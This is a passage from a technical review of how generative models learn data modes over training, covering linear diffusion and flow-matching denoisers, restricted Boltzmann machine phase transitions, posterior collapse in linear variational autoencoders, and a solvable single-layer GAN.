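dw/dτ = 8ηw[λ − (σ² + λ)w].

The solution is a logistic curve,

w(τ) = w*/[1 + (w*/Q − 1)e^(−8ηλτ)],

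where Q is the initial value of w. If Q is exactly zero, the mode never emerges, because the gradient for P vanishes as well.

The factor of 8 depends on the two layers sharing the matrix P, so that every entry of P receives a gradient from each layer. Two separate layers with equal starting weights would follow the same curve with a factor of 4.

Noise has a different role here than in the one-layer model. It lowers the final value w* but does not affect the growth rate 8ηλ, because the penalty σ²w² involves the fourth power of the entries of P, which is negligible while those entries are small. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, had already derived this behaviour for a two-layer network that removes noise of one fixed strength. In their solution, noise does not change the learning time when the weights start small. Ordinary weight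 decay, which penalises the squared weights of each layer, lengthens the initial plateau even when its strength is chosen to give the same final weights.

Wang and Pehlevan give the emergence time of the two-layer weight as

τ = ln 2/(8ηλ).

The formula is exact and independent of both the noise level and the starting weight Q only because it defines emergence as the moment the weight reaches the harmonic mean of Q and its final value w*. When Q is tiny, this mean is about 2Q, so the formula gives the time for a negligible weight to double, say from 0.001 to 0.002, even though its final value may be close to 1.

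The time to reach half the final value is

τ = ln(w*/Q − 1)/(8ηλ),

which does depend on the starting weight. If w* is near 1, this is about 10 times the harmonic-mean time for Q = 0.001 and about 20 times for Q = 0.000001. The next table compares the two definitions for Q = 0.001 and 2η = 1.

| Mode variance λ | Harmonic mean, either σ | Half of final weight, σ = 0.1 | Half of final weight, σ = 1 |
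|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 17 | 11 |

Under the half-value definition, the weakest mode at σ = 1 takes 66 times as long to learn as the strongest, compared with only 10 times in the one-layer model. Depth therefore preserves much of the gap in learning times that heavy noise would otherwise shrink. Noise still has a small effect through w*, because a weight with a lower final value has less far to grow.

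More layers lengthen the plateau. In an aligned network of L equal layers, a small weight w grows at a rate proportional to λw^(2−2/L). The time it stays near zero still scales as 1/λ, but for L above 2 it increases as a power of 1/Q instead of logarithmically. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, shift the starting value of w without changing its equation. With these connections and small initial layer weights, w starts near 1, so there is no plateau.

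### Non-zero means and other starting weights

If the data have a non-zero mean, the weights and the bias can both reproduce it, and they interfere with each other. For a single mode along which the mean has size m, the equations are

dw/dτ = 2η[λ + m² − mb − (λ + m² + σ²)w] and db/dτ = 2η(m − b − mw).

For example, when λ = 1, σ = 1, m = 3 and 2η = 1, the optimal weight is 0.5. If w and b start at zero, w overshoots to 0.82 by τ = 0.44, because raising w is at first the quickest way to reproduce the mean. As the bias gradually takes over reproducing the mean, w falls back. It needs about 25 units of time to settle within 1% of its target, compared with 2.3 for centred data. Wang and Pehlevan note that a dataset's mean usually lies along its high-variance modes. An uncentred dataset can therefore delay the modes that would otherwise be learned first, while modes with no overlap with the mean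 keep their usual rates.

Unaligned starting weights matter less in the one-layer model. The response of W to an input along mode k converges at the rate 2η(σ² + λₖ) from any starting point. Without alignment, however, the samples can't be calculated mode by mode, because the matrices at different noise levels no longer commute. Mixing between modes also fades at a rate that depends on the mode it comes from, so mixing from low-variance modes lasts longest.

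In the two-layer model, unwanted mixing between modes can grow before it fades. Wang and Pehlevan approximate this process for two modes with variances λₖ > λₘ. While both modes are small, the mixing grows at a rate of 4η(λₖ + λₘ), halfway between the growth rates of the two modes. Once the stronger mode has emerged, the mixing decays at a rate proportional to λₖ − λₘ, and faster once the weaker mode has emerged too. Two modes with nearly equal variances can therefore stay mixed for some time, and samples generated during that time may contain correlations that the data lack.

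Large initial weights change the direction in which some modes have to move. If w has the same initial value Q at every noise level, the untrained model generates a variance of

σ_T²(σ₀/σ_T)^(2(1−Q))

along every mode. This is 0.000004 for Q = 0, but 0.16 for Q = 0.5. In the second case, modes with λ above 0.16 must end up higher than they began, and the others must end up lower. Wang and Pehlevan find that the inverse-variance law then splits into two branches, with a separate fitted line for each group.

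The curves are also not always simple sigmoids. For λ = 1 and Q = 0.5, the one-layer formula gives a generated variance that falls from 0.16 to about 0.01 during training, then rises to 1. It falls at first because training corrects the high-noise weights first. These weights then remove excess variance early in generation, but the low-noise weights are still too small to preserve what remains.

EDM networks start from a different point because they add a scaled copy of the noisy image to the network's output. The scale factor is 0.25/(σ² + 0.25) in Wang and Pehlevan's experiments. If the network contributed nothing at first, the scaled copy alone would be the ideal denoiser for data with a variance of 0.25 in every direction, and the samples would look like uniform noise. Training would then have to raise the samples' variance along the few leading modes of an image dataset and lower it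 along the many weak ones.

### Flow matching

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to data. It trains on mixtures (1 − t)z + tx₀ of noise and a clean image, with t running from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data, and the target is the difference x₀ − z. For a one-layer linear network and zero-mean data, Wang and Pehlevan find that the weight along a mode converges at the rate

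2η[t²λ + (1 − t)²].

Near t = 0 all modes learn at the same speed, and near t = 1 the speed is proportional to λ. The speed is lowest at t = 1/(1 + λ), where it equals 2ηλ/(1 + λ). (Wang and Pehlevan call this the point of fastest convergence, but the expression has its minimum there.) The shared-matrix network PPᵀ does not suit this objective because it cannot produce negative weights, and the best weight is negative for t below 1/(1 + λ).

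If the weights start at zero, the untrained model leaves the noise as it is, so the generated variance starts at 1 along every mode. It then follows

V = λ exp[E₁(2ηλτ) − E₁(2ητ)],

where E₁ is the exponential integral, a function that is large near zero and falls off quickly. With 2η = 1, a mode with λ = 0.01 comes within 10% of its target at τ = 153, and one with λ = 0.1 does so at τ = 15. However, modes with λ = 10 and λ = 100 both take about 1.5.

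Under this definition, the inverse-variance law holds only for modes with less variance than the initial noise, because the lowest rate, 2ηλ/(1 + λ), is close to 2ηλ when λ is small but levels off at 2η when λ is large. By contrast, the rate in the one-layer diffusion model, 2η(σ² + λ), never falls below 2ηλ.

Wang and Pehlevan report an exponent close to −1 for flow matching when the threshold is the harmonic mean of a mode's starting and final values. For a mode that has to grow from 1 to 100, this threshold is 1.98, so the result again describes how soon the mode doubles.

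## Restricted Boltzmann machines: modes learned through successive phase transitions

A linear denoiser can generate only a single Gaussian, but many datasets fall into separate clusters. The restricted Boltzmann machine is one of the simplest generative models that can learn clusters, and theorists can still solve much of its early training. It first learns the data modes in order of variance, much as a linear network does. When the weights for a mode pass a critical size, the learned distribution splits.

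### Energy and training

A restricted Boltzmann machine has two layers of units. The visible units vᵢ represent the data, for example black and white pixels with values of −1 and +1. The hidden units hₐ have no counterpart in the data and serve to create dependencies between the visible ones. A weight Wᵢₐ connects each visible unit to each hidden unit, but no weights connect units within a layer. Leaving out the biases of individual units, a configuration has the energy

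E(v, h) = −Σ vᵢWᵢₐhₐ,

and its probability is proportional to e^(−E). Configurations in which units joined by positive weights agree have low energy and are therefore common.

Suppose two pixels connect to the same hidden unit with weights of 1. Summing e^(−E) over the hidden unit's two values gives e² + e⁻² ≈ 7.52 for each image with matching pixels and 2 for each image with opposite pixels. The machine therefore generates matching pixels 79% of the time, although no weight connects the pixels directly.

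Training increases the log-likelihood ℒ, the average logarithm of the probability that the machine gives to the training examples. Harsh, Tubiana and colleagues (2020), in *'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines*, derive its gradient:

∂ℒ/∂Wᵢₐ = ⟨vᵢhₐ⟩_data − ⟨vᵢhₐ⟩_model.

The first average is taken with the visible units fixed to training examples and the hidden units free to respond. The second is taken over configurations that the machine generates. If the two pixels matched in 90% of training images, the first average would be 0.87 and the second 0.76, so both weights would grow.

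The second average is harder to compute because an exact calculation would sum over far too many configurations. Programs usually estimate it by Gibbs sampling, which alternately draws all the hidden units given the visible ones and all the visible units given the hidden ones. A common shortcut, persistent contrastive divergence, keeps the same sampling chains running throughout training and advances them by a few steps before each weight update.

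### The linear stage

Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2017), in *Spectral Dynamics of Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, tracked the singular value decomposition of the weight matrix during training. Each singular value w is the strength of one pattern of connections between the layers. The corresponding singular vector on the visible side has one entry per pixel, so it can be compared directly with a data mode.

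While the weights are small, the machine behaves approximately as if its units were Gaussian. In that approximation, with unit variances, the singular vectors rotate until they line up with the data modes. Each singular value then follows

dw/dτ = w[λ − 1/(1 − w²)].

The term 1/(1 − w²) is the machine's variance along the mode, so the bracket is the data's variance minus the machine's, and growth stops when the two are equal. The factor w outside the bracket makes growth start slowly, as in a two-layer linear network.

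The generated variance starts near 1 along every mode and cannot fall below 1, because w² is never negative. A mode with λ below 1 therefore never develops, and its weights shrink to zero. A mode above this threshold initially grows at the rate λ − 1. Modes with variances of 9 and 3 have initial rates of 8 and 2, a larger ratio than the inverse-variance law for linear denoisers would give. However, the threshold depends on holding the variances of the units fixed. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2018), in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics*, also considered a version in which these variances shrink as the weights grow, which gradually lowers the threshold towards zero for all modes.

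To test the linear theory, Decelle and colleagues trained a machine with binary units on MNIST. A few singular values rose out of the range expected for a random matrix, while many others fell towards zero. After one pass through the data, the ten leading singular vectors looked the same as the data's leading modes.

A machine with Gaussian units can produce only one cloud of samples. With binary units, Decelle and colleagues expect the linear description to fail as soon as one singular value passes a critical size. They compare this to a magnet cooling below a critical temperature, when its atoms stop pointing in random directions and align in one of two directions. Growing weights have the same effect in the machine as falling temperature has in the magnet.

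### Two clusters and one transition

Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, worked out this change for a simple dataset with two clusters. Every image has N pixels of ±1 and is a noisy copy either of a fixed pattern ξ or of its negative. The agreement between an image and the pattern is the average of ξᵢvᵢ over the pixels, and it is close to +m in one cluster and −m in the other. A parameter β controls the noise through

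m = tanh(βm),

which has a non-zero solution only for β above 1. For β = 1.4, m is 0.81, which means that about 91% of pixels match the pattern or its negative.

The machine has a single Gaussian hidden unit with weights wᵢ. Averaging over the hidden unit leaves a distribution of images proportional to

exp[(Σ wᵢvᵢ)²/2N].

With small random weights, the model generates images that are nearly pure noise, so its term in the gradient is negligible. The data term makes the weights grow as e^(m²τ) along ξ and leaves them unchanged in every other direction.

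Let w be the size of the weight per pixel once the weights point along ξ. The generated variance along the pattern is again 1/(1 − w²), so it is 2 at w² = 0.5, 10 at w² = 0.9 and 100 at w² = 0.99. With 900 pixels and β = 1.4, the data's variance in this direction is about 600. Gaussian units could match this variance with a single, very elongated cluster and w just below 1. Binary pixels can't form such a cluster, and when w reaches 1 the learned distribution starts to split into two clusters, one on each side of zero.

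Physicists describe such a change with the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the average image responds to a small push towards the pattern. The susceptibility is proportional to the generated variance in that direction, and for infinitely many pixels it diverges at w = 1. The split is a second-order phase transition, meaning that the distance between the two clusters grows continuously from zero. At w² = 1.2, for example, the agreement between samples and the pattern is ±0.66. Training ends at w = √β, or 1.18 for β = 1.4, so the machine begins to separate the clusters only when its weights have reached 85% of their final size.

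### Two correlated patterns

With more than two clusters, the order of learning becomes less obvious. Bachtis and colleagues considered data that cluster around two patterns, ξ¹ and ξ², and their negatives. The patterns agree on a fraction (1 + κ)/2 of the pixels and are opposite on the rest, where κ is their correlation. For example, the letters E and F, each shown in black on white and in white on black, would form such a dataset. In the same color scheme, the two letters differ only in the pixels of the bottom bar.

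Define

η¹ = (ξ¹ + ξ²)/2 and η² = (ξ¹ − ξ²)/2.

The first vector is non-zero only where the patterns agree, and the second only where they differ. In the example, η¹ contains the shared strokes and background, and η² contains the bottom bar. The correlation between two pixels in the data is

⟨vᵢvⱼ⟩ = r²ηᵢ¹ηⱼ¹ + p²ηᵢ²ηⱼ²,

where r and p measure how reliably the images follow the patterns in the two regions. There are no terms that mix η¹ and η², because each version of the bottom bar appears equally often with each version of the shared strokes. The modes of the covariance matrix are therefore η¹ and η², and neither is the centre of a cluster.

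Bachtis and colleagues gave the machine two Gaussian hidden units. Starting from small weights, the component along η¹ grows at the rate r²(1 + κ)/2 and the component along η² at the rate p²(1 − κ)/2. Each rate is the variance of the mode divided by N, so the mode with larger variance grows faster. If the starting weights have a component of about 1/√N per pixel along each mode, a mode with growth rate g reaches its transition at

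τ = ln N/(2g).

Suppose the patterns agree on three quarters of the pixels (κ = 0.5) and the images contain almost no noise (r and p are close to 1). The growth rates are then about 0.75 and 0.25.

| Mode | Growth rate | Transition time, N = 1,000 | Transition time, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η¹, shared pixels | 0.75 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| η², differing pixels | 0.25 | 13.8 | 27.6 |

The second transition takes three times as long to reach as the first, whatever the number of pixels N, but the interval between them grows with ln N. With 1,000 pixels, the weight along η² is only a tenth of its critical value when the first transition occurs. The first transition doesn't slow this weight's growth, because the correlations that the machine then generates are all among the shared pixels.

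Between τ = 4.6 and τ = 13.8, the learned distribution has two clusters, centred on η¹ and −η¹. A sample from the first cluster has the strokes that E and F share, with random pixels where E has a bottom bar and F does not. It matches E and F equally well, at up to 87.5% of the pixels, although no training image looks like it. At the second transition, each cluster splits, and the machine can generate E and F separately.

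A direction that a model learns early may therefore be a mixture of the features that generated the data rather than any one of them. Early training depends on the data only through correlations between pairs of pixels, and in this dataset the leading direction of those correlations is a mixture of the patterns that generated the images. A researcher who inspected the weights at τ = 10 could easily mistake η¹ for a typical image.

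Even the final weights need not match the patterns. In this machine, rotating the weights of the two hidden units into each other doesn't change the likelihood, so training determines the plane that contains ξ¹ and ξ² but not which hidden unit represents which pattern. The learned distribution is the same in every case, and this is one reason to look at samples as well as weights.

### Genomes, digits and faces

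Bachtis and colleagues then trained machines with many binary hidden units on three real datasets. One records, for 805 genes in each of many people, whether mutations are present (1) or absent (0) relative to a reference sequence. The others are MNIST digits and black-and-white CelebA faces. Binary hidden units let the machine represent correlations among more than two pixels independently of the pairwise correlations, which Gaussian hidden units can't do.

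In the machines trained on the genome and MNIST data, the singular values of the weights rose one after another in sharp steps. The distribution learned by the genome model changed along with them. Early in training, its samples formed a single Gaussian cloud. The cloud split in two along the first singular vector once the first singular value passed about 4, and a second split followed along the second singular vector. The genome data have several well-separated clusters, which correspond to the people's continental origins.

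The theory predicts a critical singular value of 4 for a machine whose weights contain a single pattern and whose units have no biases. The value is 4 rather than 1 because these machines use units of 0 and 1 instead of ±1, which makes the equivalent weights four times as large. The curves for CelebA fitted this value, but those for MNIST fitted 4.45 and those for the genome data 5.25. Bachtis and colleagues expected biases to raise the critical value somewhat. In the theory, the square of the singular value drives the transition, and for the genome data that square was 72% above the prediction. The theory is therefore only a rough guide to when the first split occurs in real data.

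The theory predicts the shape of the transition better. Once Bachtis and colleagues had set the critical value for MNIST, the predicted susceptibility followed the measured one over several orders of magnitude, with no other adjustable parameter. They also tested how the transition changes with the size of the machine. A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinite system. In a finite one, it is blurred over a range that narrows as the system grows. For this kind of transition, theory predicts that the susceptibility at the critical point grows as √N, where N is now √(number of visible units × number of hidden units), and that the blurred range narrows by the same factor.

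The MNIST machines ranged from 14 × 14 pixels with 250 hidden units to 56 × 56 pixels with 4,000. N therefore increased 16-fold, so the susceptibility at the critical point should be four times as high and the blurred range four times as narrow. After rescaling by these factors, the curves for different sizes overlapped near the transition, most closely for the largest machines. The same rescaling worked for CelebA and the genome data. There is no reason to expect this scaling from a fast but smooth change in the weights.

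Bachtis and colleagues also tested the CelebA machine after its first split. They added a bias that favoured one of the two clusters, then slowly reversed it. The samples tended to stay in the old cluster for a while after the bias began to favour the other, then jumped across. Physicists expect this delay, called hysteresis, when a distribution has two clusters separated by a region of low probability.

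The evidence for the later transitions is weaker. On MNIST, the susceptibilities of the first ten modes rose in turn, each at a singular value near 4. But the size test covered only the first transition, and Bachtis and colleagues say that the subsequent ones "may be of similar mean-field nature". *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) interprets the second transition as the point where the weights stop consisting of a single pattern, but finds the later ones harder to explain this way. It also lists earlier reports of comparable transitions in Gaussian mixture models and in modern Hopfield networks, a type of associative memory.

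### Alignment with the data modes is temporary

In the genome experiment, the first two singular vectors matched the first two data modes for a while and then moved away from them. Bachtis and colleagues attribute this to the machine learning better patterns for encoding the data, and call it a limitation of current theory. Decelle and colleagues had seen the same thing on MNIST, where the singular vectors that matched the data modes after one pass through the data were visibly deformed after ten.

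The linear equations apply only while the weights are small. As they grow, the hidden units respond to more than pairwise correlations, and the modes begin to influence one another. The data modes are the best directions for matching a covariance matrix, but not necessarily for a model that can also represent clusters and higher-order structure.

Harsh and colleagues showed how different the eventual weights can be. They arranged 100 visible units in a ring and trained a machine with one hidden unit on 10,000 configurations in which neighbouring units tended to agree. No position on the ring was special and all the correlations were positive, so the leading data mode was uniform around the ring. After 100 passes through the data, however, the weights formed a single localised bump. Its width was proportional to the distance over which the units were correlated, and its position depended on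 the random starting weights. The singular vector of a trained machine is therefore not a reliable estimate of a data mode, even if the two matched earlier in training.

### Limited data

The analyses so far assume the data's correlations are known, but a real training set gives only noisy estimates of them. In *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Xu, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2025) studied machines with a few hidden units, trained on data with noise of variance 1 in every direction and extra variance along a few modes. If there are α training examples per dimension, a machine can detect a mode only when its extra variance exceeds 1/√α. With two examples per dimension the limit is 0.71, and halving it requires four times as many examples. Below the limit no method can tell the signal from noise, so longer training does not help. Harsh and colleagues found a similar minimum for their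 ring data, and below it the weights were mostly noise.

Xu and colleagues also made the theory more rigorous. They describe the analysis by Bachtis and colleagues as non-rigorous, and object that the non-linear theory of Decelle and colleagues assumes the weights have a simple random structure that training destroys. Their own equations describe gradient descent exactly in the limit of infinite dimensions, and agreed with simulations in 4,000 dimensions. Under further assumptions, they show that some solutions assign different signals to different hidden units, which a singular value decomposition can't do when the signals have equal strength. However, training from random weights may not find these solutions.

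### Modes in the weights and modes in the samples

Near each transition, Gibbs sampling slows down. Theory predicts that the relaxation time, the number of steps a sampling chain needs to become effectively independent of its starting point, doubles when the distance to the critical point halves. The machines that Bachtis and colleagues trained on MNIST followed this prediction. The samples used to compute the gradient are therefore least reliable when a new mode is emerging. The cascade still appeared on MNIST when training used only 10 sampling steps per update instead of 100, and even when the chains restarted from random images at every update, although the susceptibilities were often less clear.

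Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, solved a model in which the weights and the sampling chain evolve together. It has no hidden units. Its samples x lie on a sphere, and its energy is −½xᵀWx. At first, random noise in the weights hides any trace of the data. A data mode of strength c (its variance, suitably rescaled) stands out from this noise at the time

τ = −(2/γ) ln(1 − √(γT)/c),

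where γ is the weight decay and T is the amount of noise in the weight updates. For γ = T = 0.5, a mode with c = 4 stands out at τ = 0.53 and one with c = 1 at τ = 2.8, while modes with c of 0.5 or less never do.

A mode that stands out in the weights appears in the samples only after a second transition. With strong weight decay, a fully trained model can have weights aligned with a data mode and still generate samples spread almost evenly over the sphere. Tulinski and colleagues found something similar in strongly regularised Boltzmann machines trained on protein sequences. Some learned modes matched leading modes of the data but were nearly absent from the generated sequences. Multiplying all the energies by a constant above 1 during sampling made low-energy sequences more common and made these modes more visible in the samples. The time at which a mode emerges can therefore depend on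 whether a researcher measures it in the weights or in the samples.

The solution also shows that training cannot reach the correct final model when the sampling chain takes fewer than a critical number of steps per weight update. Slightly more steps can still leave a bias, in which the leading weight mode grows past its correct value and its alignment with the data later declines. The protein models showed the same overshoot. The calculation is not rigorous and assumes data with only a few dominant directions, but simulations of finite systems agreed with it. In the solved model, stopping training early avoids much of the damage from slow sampling but brings no benefit when sampling is fast enough.

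## Linear variational autoencoders and single-layer adversarial networks: modes that are never learned

A Boltzmann machine with fixed unit variances never learns modes below a threshold variance, whereas a linear denoiser learns them late. At a single checkpoint, a mode that will be learned late can look identical to one that will never be learned. Linear variational autoencoders may also never learn some modes because of their training objective, and single-layer adversarial networks may never learn some because of noise in the weight updates. Theorists have calculated the threshold for both models.

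### Variational autoencoders and posterior collapse

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a Gaussian distribution over a short list of numbers z, the latent variables. The decoder turns a value of z back into an image, with Gaussian noise of variance v in every pixel. To generate a new image, the program draws z from a standard Gaussian, called the prior, and decodes it. Training minimises

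E‖x − decoder(z)‖²/(2v) + β × KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalises encodings for departing from the prior, and its weight β is 1 in the standard version. If training also adjusts v, the loss has a further term that grows with ln v and keeps v from becoming too large.

Sometimes the encoder returns the prior for a latent dimension regardless of the image, and the decoder ignores that dimension, a failure called posterior collapse. Many researchers blamed the penalty term, since a collapsed dimension adds nothing to it.

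Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, examined the case in which both networks are linear. Let w be the decoder's weight along a data mode of variance λ. The generated variance along that mode is g = w² + v. With β = 1 and the best possible encoder, the mode contributes

½(λ/g + ln g)

to the loss, which is lowest at g = λ. But g cannot fall below v, so the best weight is

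w² = λ − v if λ > v, and w = 0 otherwise.

The model therefore does not use a mode with less variance than the decoder's noise, because the noise alone produces too much variance in that direction. The next table shows the result for a model with three latent dimensions and modes with variances of 10, 1 and 0.1.

| Decoder noise v | Squared weights w² | Generated variances | Unused latent dimensions |
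|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 10, 1, 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.5, 0.5, 0 | 10, 1, 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8, 0, 0 | 10, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20 | 3 |

If a program displays the decoder's output without adding the noise, the variance along each mode is w² instead of g, so an excluded mode is missing from the images entirely.

This optimum is the same as that of probabilistic principal component analysis, a standard statistical model with no encoder and no separate penalty term. Lucas and colleagues also proved that the autoencoder's objective has no local optima beyond those of the simpler model. The penalty term is therefore not an independent cause of collapse in the linear case.

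The number of latent dimensions sets a second limit, because a model with k of them can learn at most k modes. When training also adjusts v, the best v is the average variance of the remaining modes. With one latent dimension, the three-mode example gives v = 0.55 and generated variances of 10, 0.55 and 0.55. With two, v is 0.1 and all three variances are correct, although no latent dimension represents the weakest mode.

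### Does learning the decoder noise prevent collapse?

Lucas and colleagues recommend training v together with the weights. If every latent dimension has collapsed, the best v is the average of all the mode variances, which is 3.7 in the example. The leading mode's variance exceeds this average unless all the variances are equal, so its weight can start to grow, and v falls as the weight grows.

Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, dispute that this is enough to prevent collapse. They show that for a general β the threshold is βv, so raising β has the same effect on collapse as raising the noise. In the three-mode example, which is consistent with both papers, the threshold for a fully collapsed model is 3.7 at β = 1, so the leading mode can escape collapse. At β = 3 the threshold is 11.1, which is above every mode, even though v has its best value.

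Deep autoencoders only partly follow the linear prediction. Lucas and colleagues trained nonlinear models with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST and counted a dimension as collapsed if its divergence from the prior was below 0.01 for at least 99% of images. The share of collapsed dimensions was 90% with v fixed at 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and 0% at 0.01. The trend was less regular on CelebA faces, where 3% collapsed at v = 1 but 33% at v = 0.1.

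When training also adjusted v on MNIST, the share of collapsed dimensions depended on v's initial value. Models ended with 74% of their dimensions collapsed when v started at 10, compared with 23% when it started at 0.01, although v finished between 1.1 and 1.4 in both cases. The linear theory does not predict this difference. Lucas and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear models get stuck in local optima.

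### How a linear autoencoder trains

The optimum does not determine how long training takes to reach it. In *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) derived equations that describe training on a stream of fresh examples and become exact as the number of data dimensions goes to infinity. Their data have background variance b in every direction and extra variance s along one signal direction, so the signal mode has variance λ = s + b. They fixed the decoder noise at v = 1.

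Let a be the encoder's weight along the signal mode and w the decoder's. For small weights, small learning rates and an encoder variance that starts at 1, their equations reduce to

dw/dτ = λa − w and da/dτ = λ(w − βa),

with time in units of 1/η. Each weight drives the other, as in a two-layer linear network, but each also decays. Setting w = λa stops the first equation, and the second then gives da/dτ = λ(λ − β)a. The pair can grow only if λ exceeds β.

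Ichikawa and Hukushima prove that the collapsed state is stable when β is above s + b, so training does not remove it, however long it runs. The table gives the growth rate of small weights for s = b = 1, where the threshold is β = 2.

| Penalty weight β | Growth rate | Time to grow a hundredfold | Final w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 8.2 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.041 | 111 | 0.1 |
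| 2.1 | −0.039 | never | 0 |

A run of length 20 would show almost no growth along this mode at either β = 1.9, where the mode is learned late, or β = 2.1, where it is never learned. The inverse-variance law also fails near the threshold. At β = 1, a mode of variance 10 grows about 107 times as fast as one of variance 1.1, but the law predicts a factor of 9.

Surplus latent dimensions can also cause a model to fit noise. Ichikawa and Hukushima gave the model two latent dimensions for data with one signal direction. Both dimensions can respond to the signal early in training before separating. If β is below b, the spare dimension then fits background noise, because the background variance is also above the threshold. For s = b = 1 and β = 0.5, fitting this noise raises the error in the recovered signal from 0.05 to 0.55, on a scale where a model that has learned nothing scores 1. The error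 is lowest at β = b, with or without the spare dimension, but the background is then exactly at the threshold, so the spare dimension's weights fade very slowly.

KL annealing, a common remedy for collapse, starts training with β near zero and raises it gradually. Ichikawa and Hukushima studied the schedule β = tanh(γτ), which rises to 1. In the example with λ = 2, small weights initially grow at a rate of 1.56 instead of 0.56, so the signal emerges sooner. The final state is the same as without annealing. Annealing too slowly delays convergence. For s = b = 1, this happens when γ is below about 0.19.

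Annealing does not make the model keep a mode that the final value of β excludes. A mode with variance 0.5 grows while β is small, but its weights shrink again once β passes 0.5, so it can appear in samples partway through a run and later disappear. Lucas and colleagues report something similar in deep autoencoders, where dimensions kept active by annealing typically collapsed after β returned to its normal value.

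### A solvable adversarial network

A generative adversarial network also consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial examples, and the discriminator assigns a score to each example, real or artificial. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the difference between its scores for real and artificial examples, and the generator to reduce that difference. Each network's updates change the other's objective, so training may not converge.

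In *A Solvable High-Dimensional Model of GAN*, Wang, Hu and Lu (2018) solved an adversarial network with a single-layer generator and a single-layer discriminator. The real data again have a background variance b in every direction and extra variances s₁, s₂, … along a few signal modes. The generator produces data of the same form with adjustable signal directions. The discriminator has a single unit vector, and it scores each example by taking half the square of the example's component along that vector. It therefore learns directions in which real examples vary more than generated ones.

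With thousands of dimensions, following every weight is impractical. Wang and colleagues instead follow the overlaps between directions, which are the cosines of the angles between them. With one signal mode, there are three:

- p, between the generator's direction and the true mode
- q, between the discriminator's direction and the true mode
- r, between the generator's direction and the discriminator's

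Each training step uses new examples, and n steps, where n is the number of dimensions, make up one unit of time. As n grows, the random fluctuations in the overlaps vanish. If the generator has the correct values of s and b, the overlaps follow

dp/dτ = η_G s r(q − pr),

dq/dτ = η_D[(s + h)q − s p r],

dr/dτ = η_D[s p q + (h − s)r] + η_G s r(1 − r²),

where η_G and η_D are the learning rates of the generator and discriminator, and

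h = (1 − η_D b/2)s r² − (1 + η_D b/2)s q² − η_D b².

The quantity h keeps the discriminator's vector at length one and includes the effect of noise. In the first equation, the generator's overlap p can change only when r is non-zero, so the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator. When all overlaps are small, the second equation becomes

dq/dτ = η_D(s − η_D b²)q.

The discriminator can detect the mode only if s exceeds η_D b². The background noise makes every update slightly random, and below this threshold the randomness erases the signal faster than the discriminator accumulates it. With a lower learning rate, the discriminator averages over more examples, which lowers the threshold. The autoencoder's threshold βv does not depend on the learning rate, because it comes from the training objective.

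Wang and colleagues tested the theory in 5,000 dimensions with η_D = 0.2, η_G = 0.04 and two signal modes of strengths 5 and 3. Their sufficient condition for success is that η_D b² lies between η_G s₁/(2η_D), which is 0.5 here, and the strength of the weaker mode, which is 3.

| Background variance b | η_D b² | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | training oscillates |
| 2 | 0.8 | the generator learns both modes |
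| 4 | 3.2 | the generator learns only the stronger mode |

The simulated overlaps closely followed the equations in all three cases. With too much noise, the generator learns nothing. Too little noise leads to oscillation, which may be why adding noise to the examples sometimes stabilises the training of practical adversarial networks. Even for the successful run, the theory gives final overlaps of about 0.90 and 0.88, where 1 would mean the modes were recovered perfectly.

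Wang and colleagues call the third outcome "mode collapsing", although the term usually refers to missing clusters. Halving both learning rates at b = 4 would reduce η_D b² to 1.6 and satisfy the condition for learning both modes.

### In sequence or together

In the successful run, the generator learned the two modes one after the other. The discriminator first aligned with the stronger mode, and the generator followed. Once the generator reproduced that mode, the discriminator's overlap with it fell back to zero. The cycle then repeated for the weaker mode.

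The generator learns the modes in sequence because the discriminator has only one direction. While the discriminator is closely aligned with the mode of strength 5, h is about −5 or lower. The growth factor for the other mode is then at most about 3 − 5 = −2, so the discriminator's overlap with that mode shrinks until the generator has learned the first.

In *Exploring the Precise Dynamics of Single-Layer GAN Models*, Bond and Doğan (2024) gave the discriminator as many directions as the generator. Different directions can then align with different modes, and the generator learns the modes together. The modes still have different growth rates, η_D(s − η_D b²), so the generator learns the stronger one faster. When different features overlapped at the start of training, the weaker mode ended almost as well aligned as the stronger one, which did not happen with a single-direction discriminator.

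On MNIST, Bond and Doğan's model learned recognisable patterns for all 36 of its features in one pass through the data. With a single-direction discriminator, half of the features were still noise after five passes. The combined angle between the learned directions and the 16 leading data modes was 2.46 for Bond and Doğan's model after one pass and 3.17 for the single-direction model after five. Training the single-direction model for up to 20 passes did not improve it further. A few extra passes were therefore not enough to learn the missing features, but the experiment does not establish whether those features were below a threshold or training had stalled for another reason.

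### Correlated signals and a mismatched generator

Both analyses assume that the signals along different modes are independent and have zero mean. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) allows the data to come from several classes, each with its own mean and correlations. Because the discriminator's score is quadratic, this structure affects training only through the signal's second-moment matrix, which contains the average products of pairs of signal components. Three datasets with the same matrix but different classes gave nearly identical training curves, much as Gaussian equivalence implies for linear denoisers.

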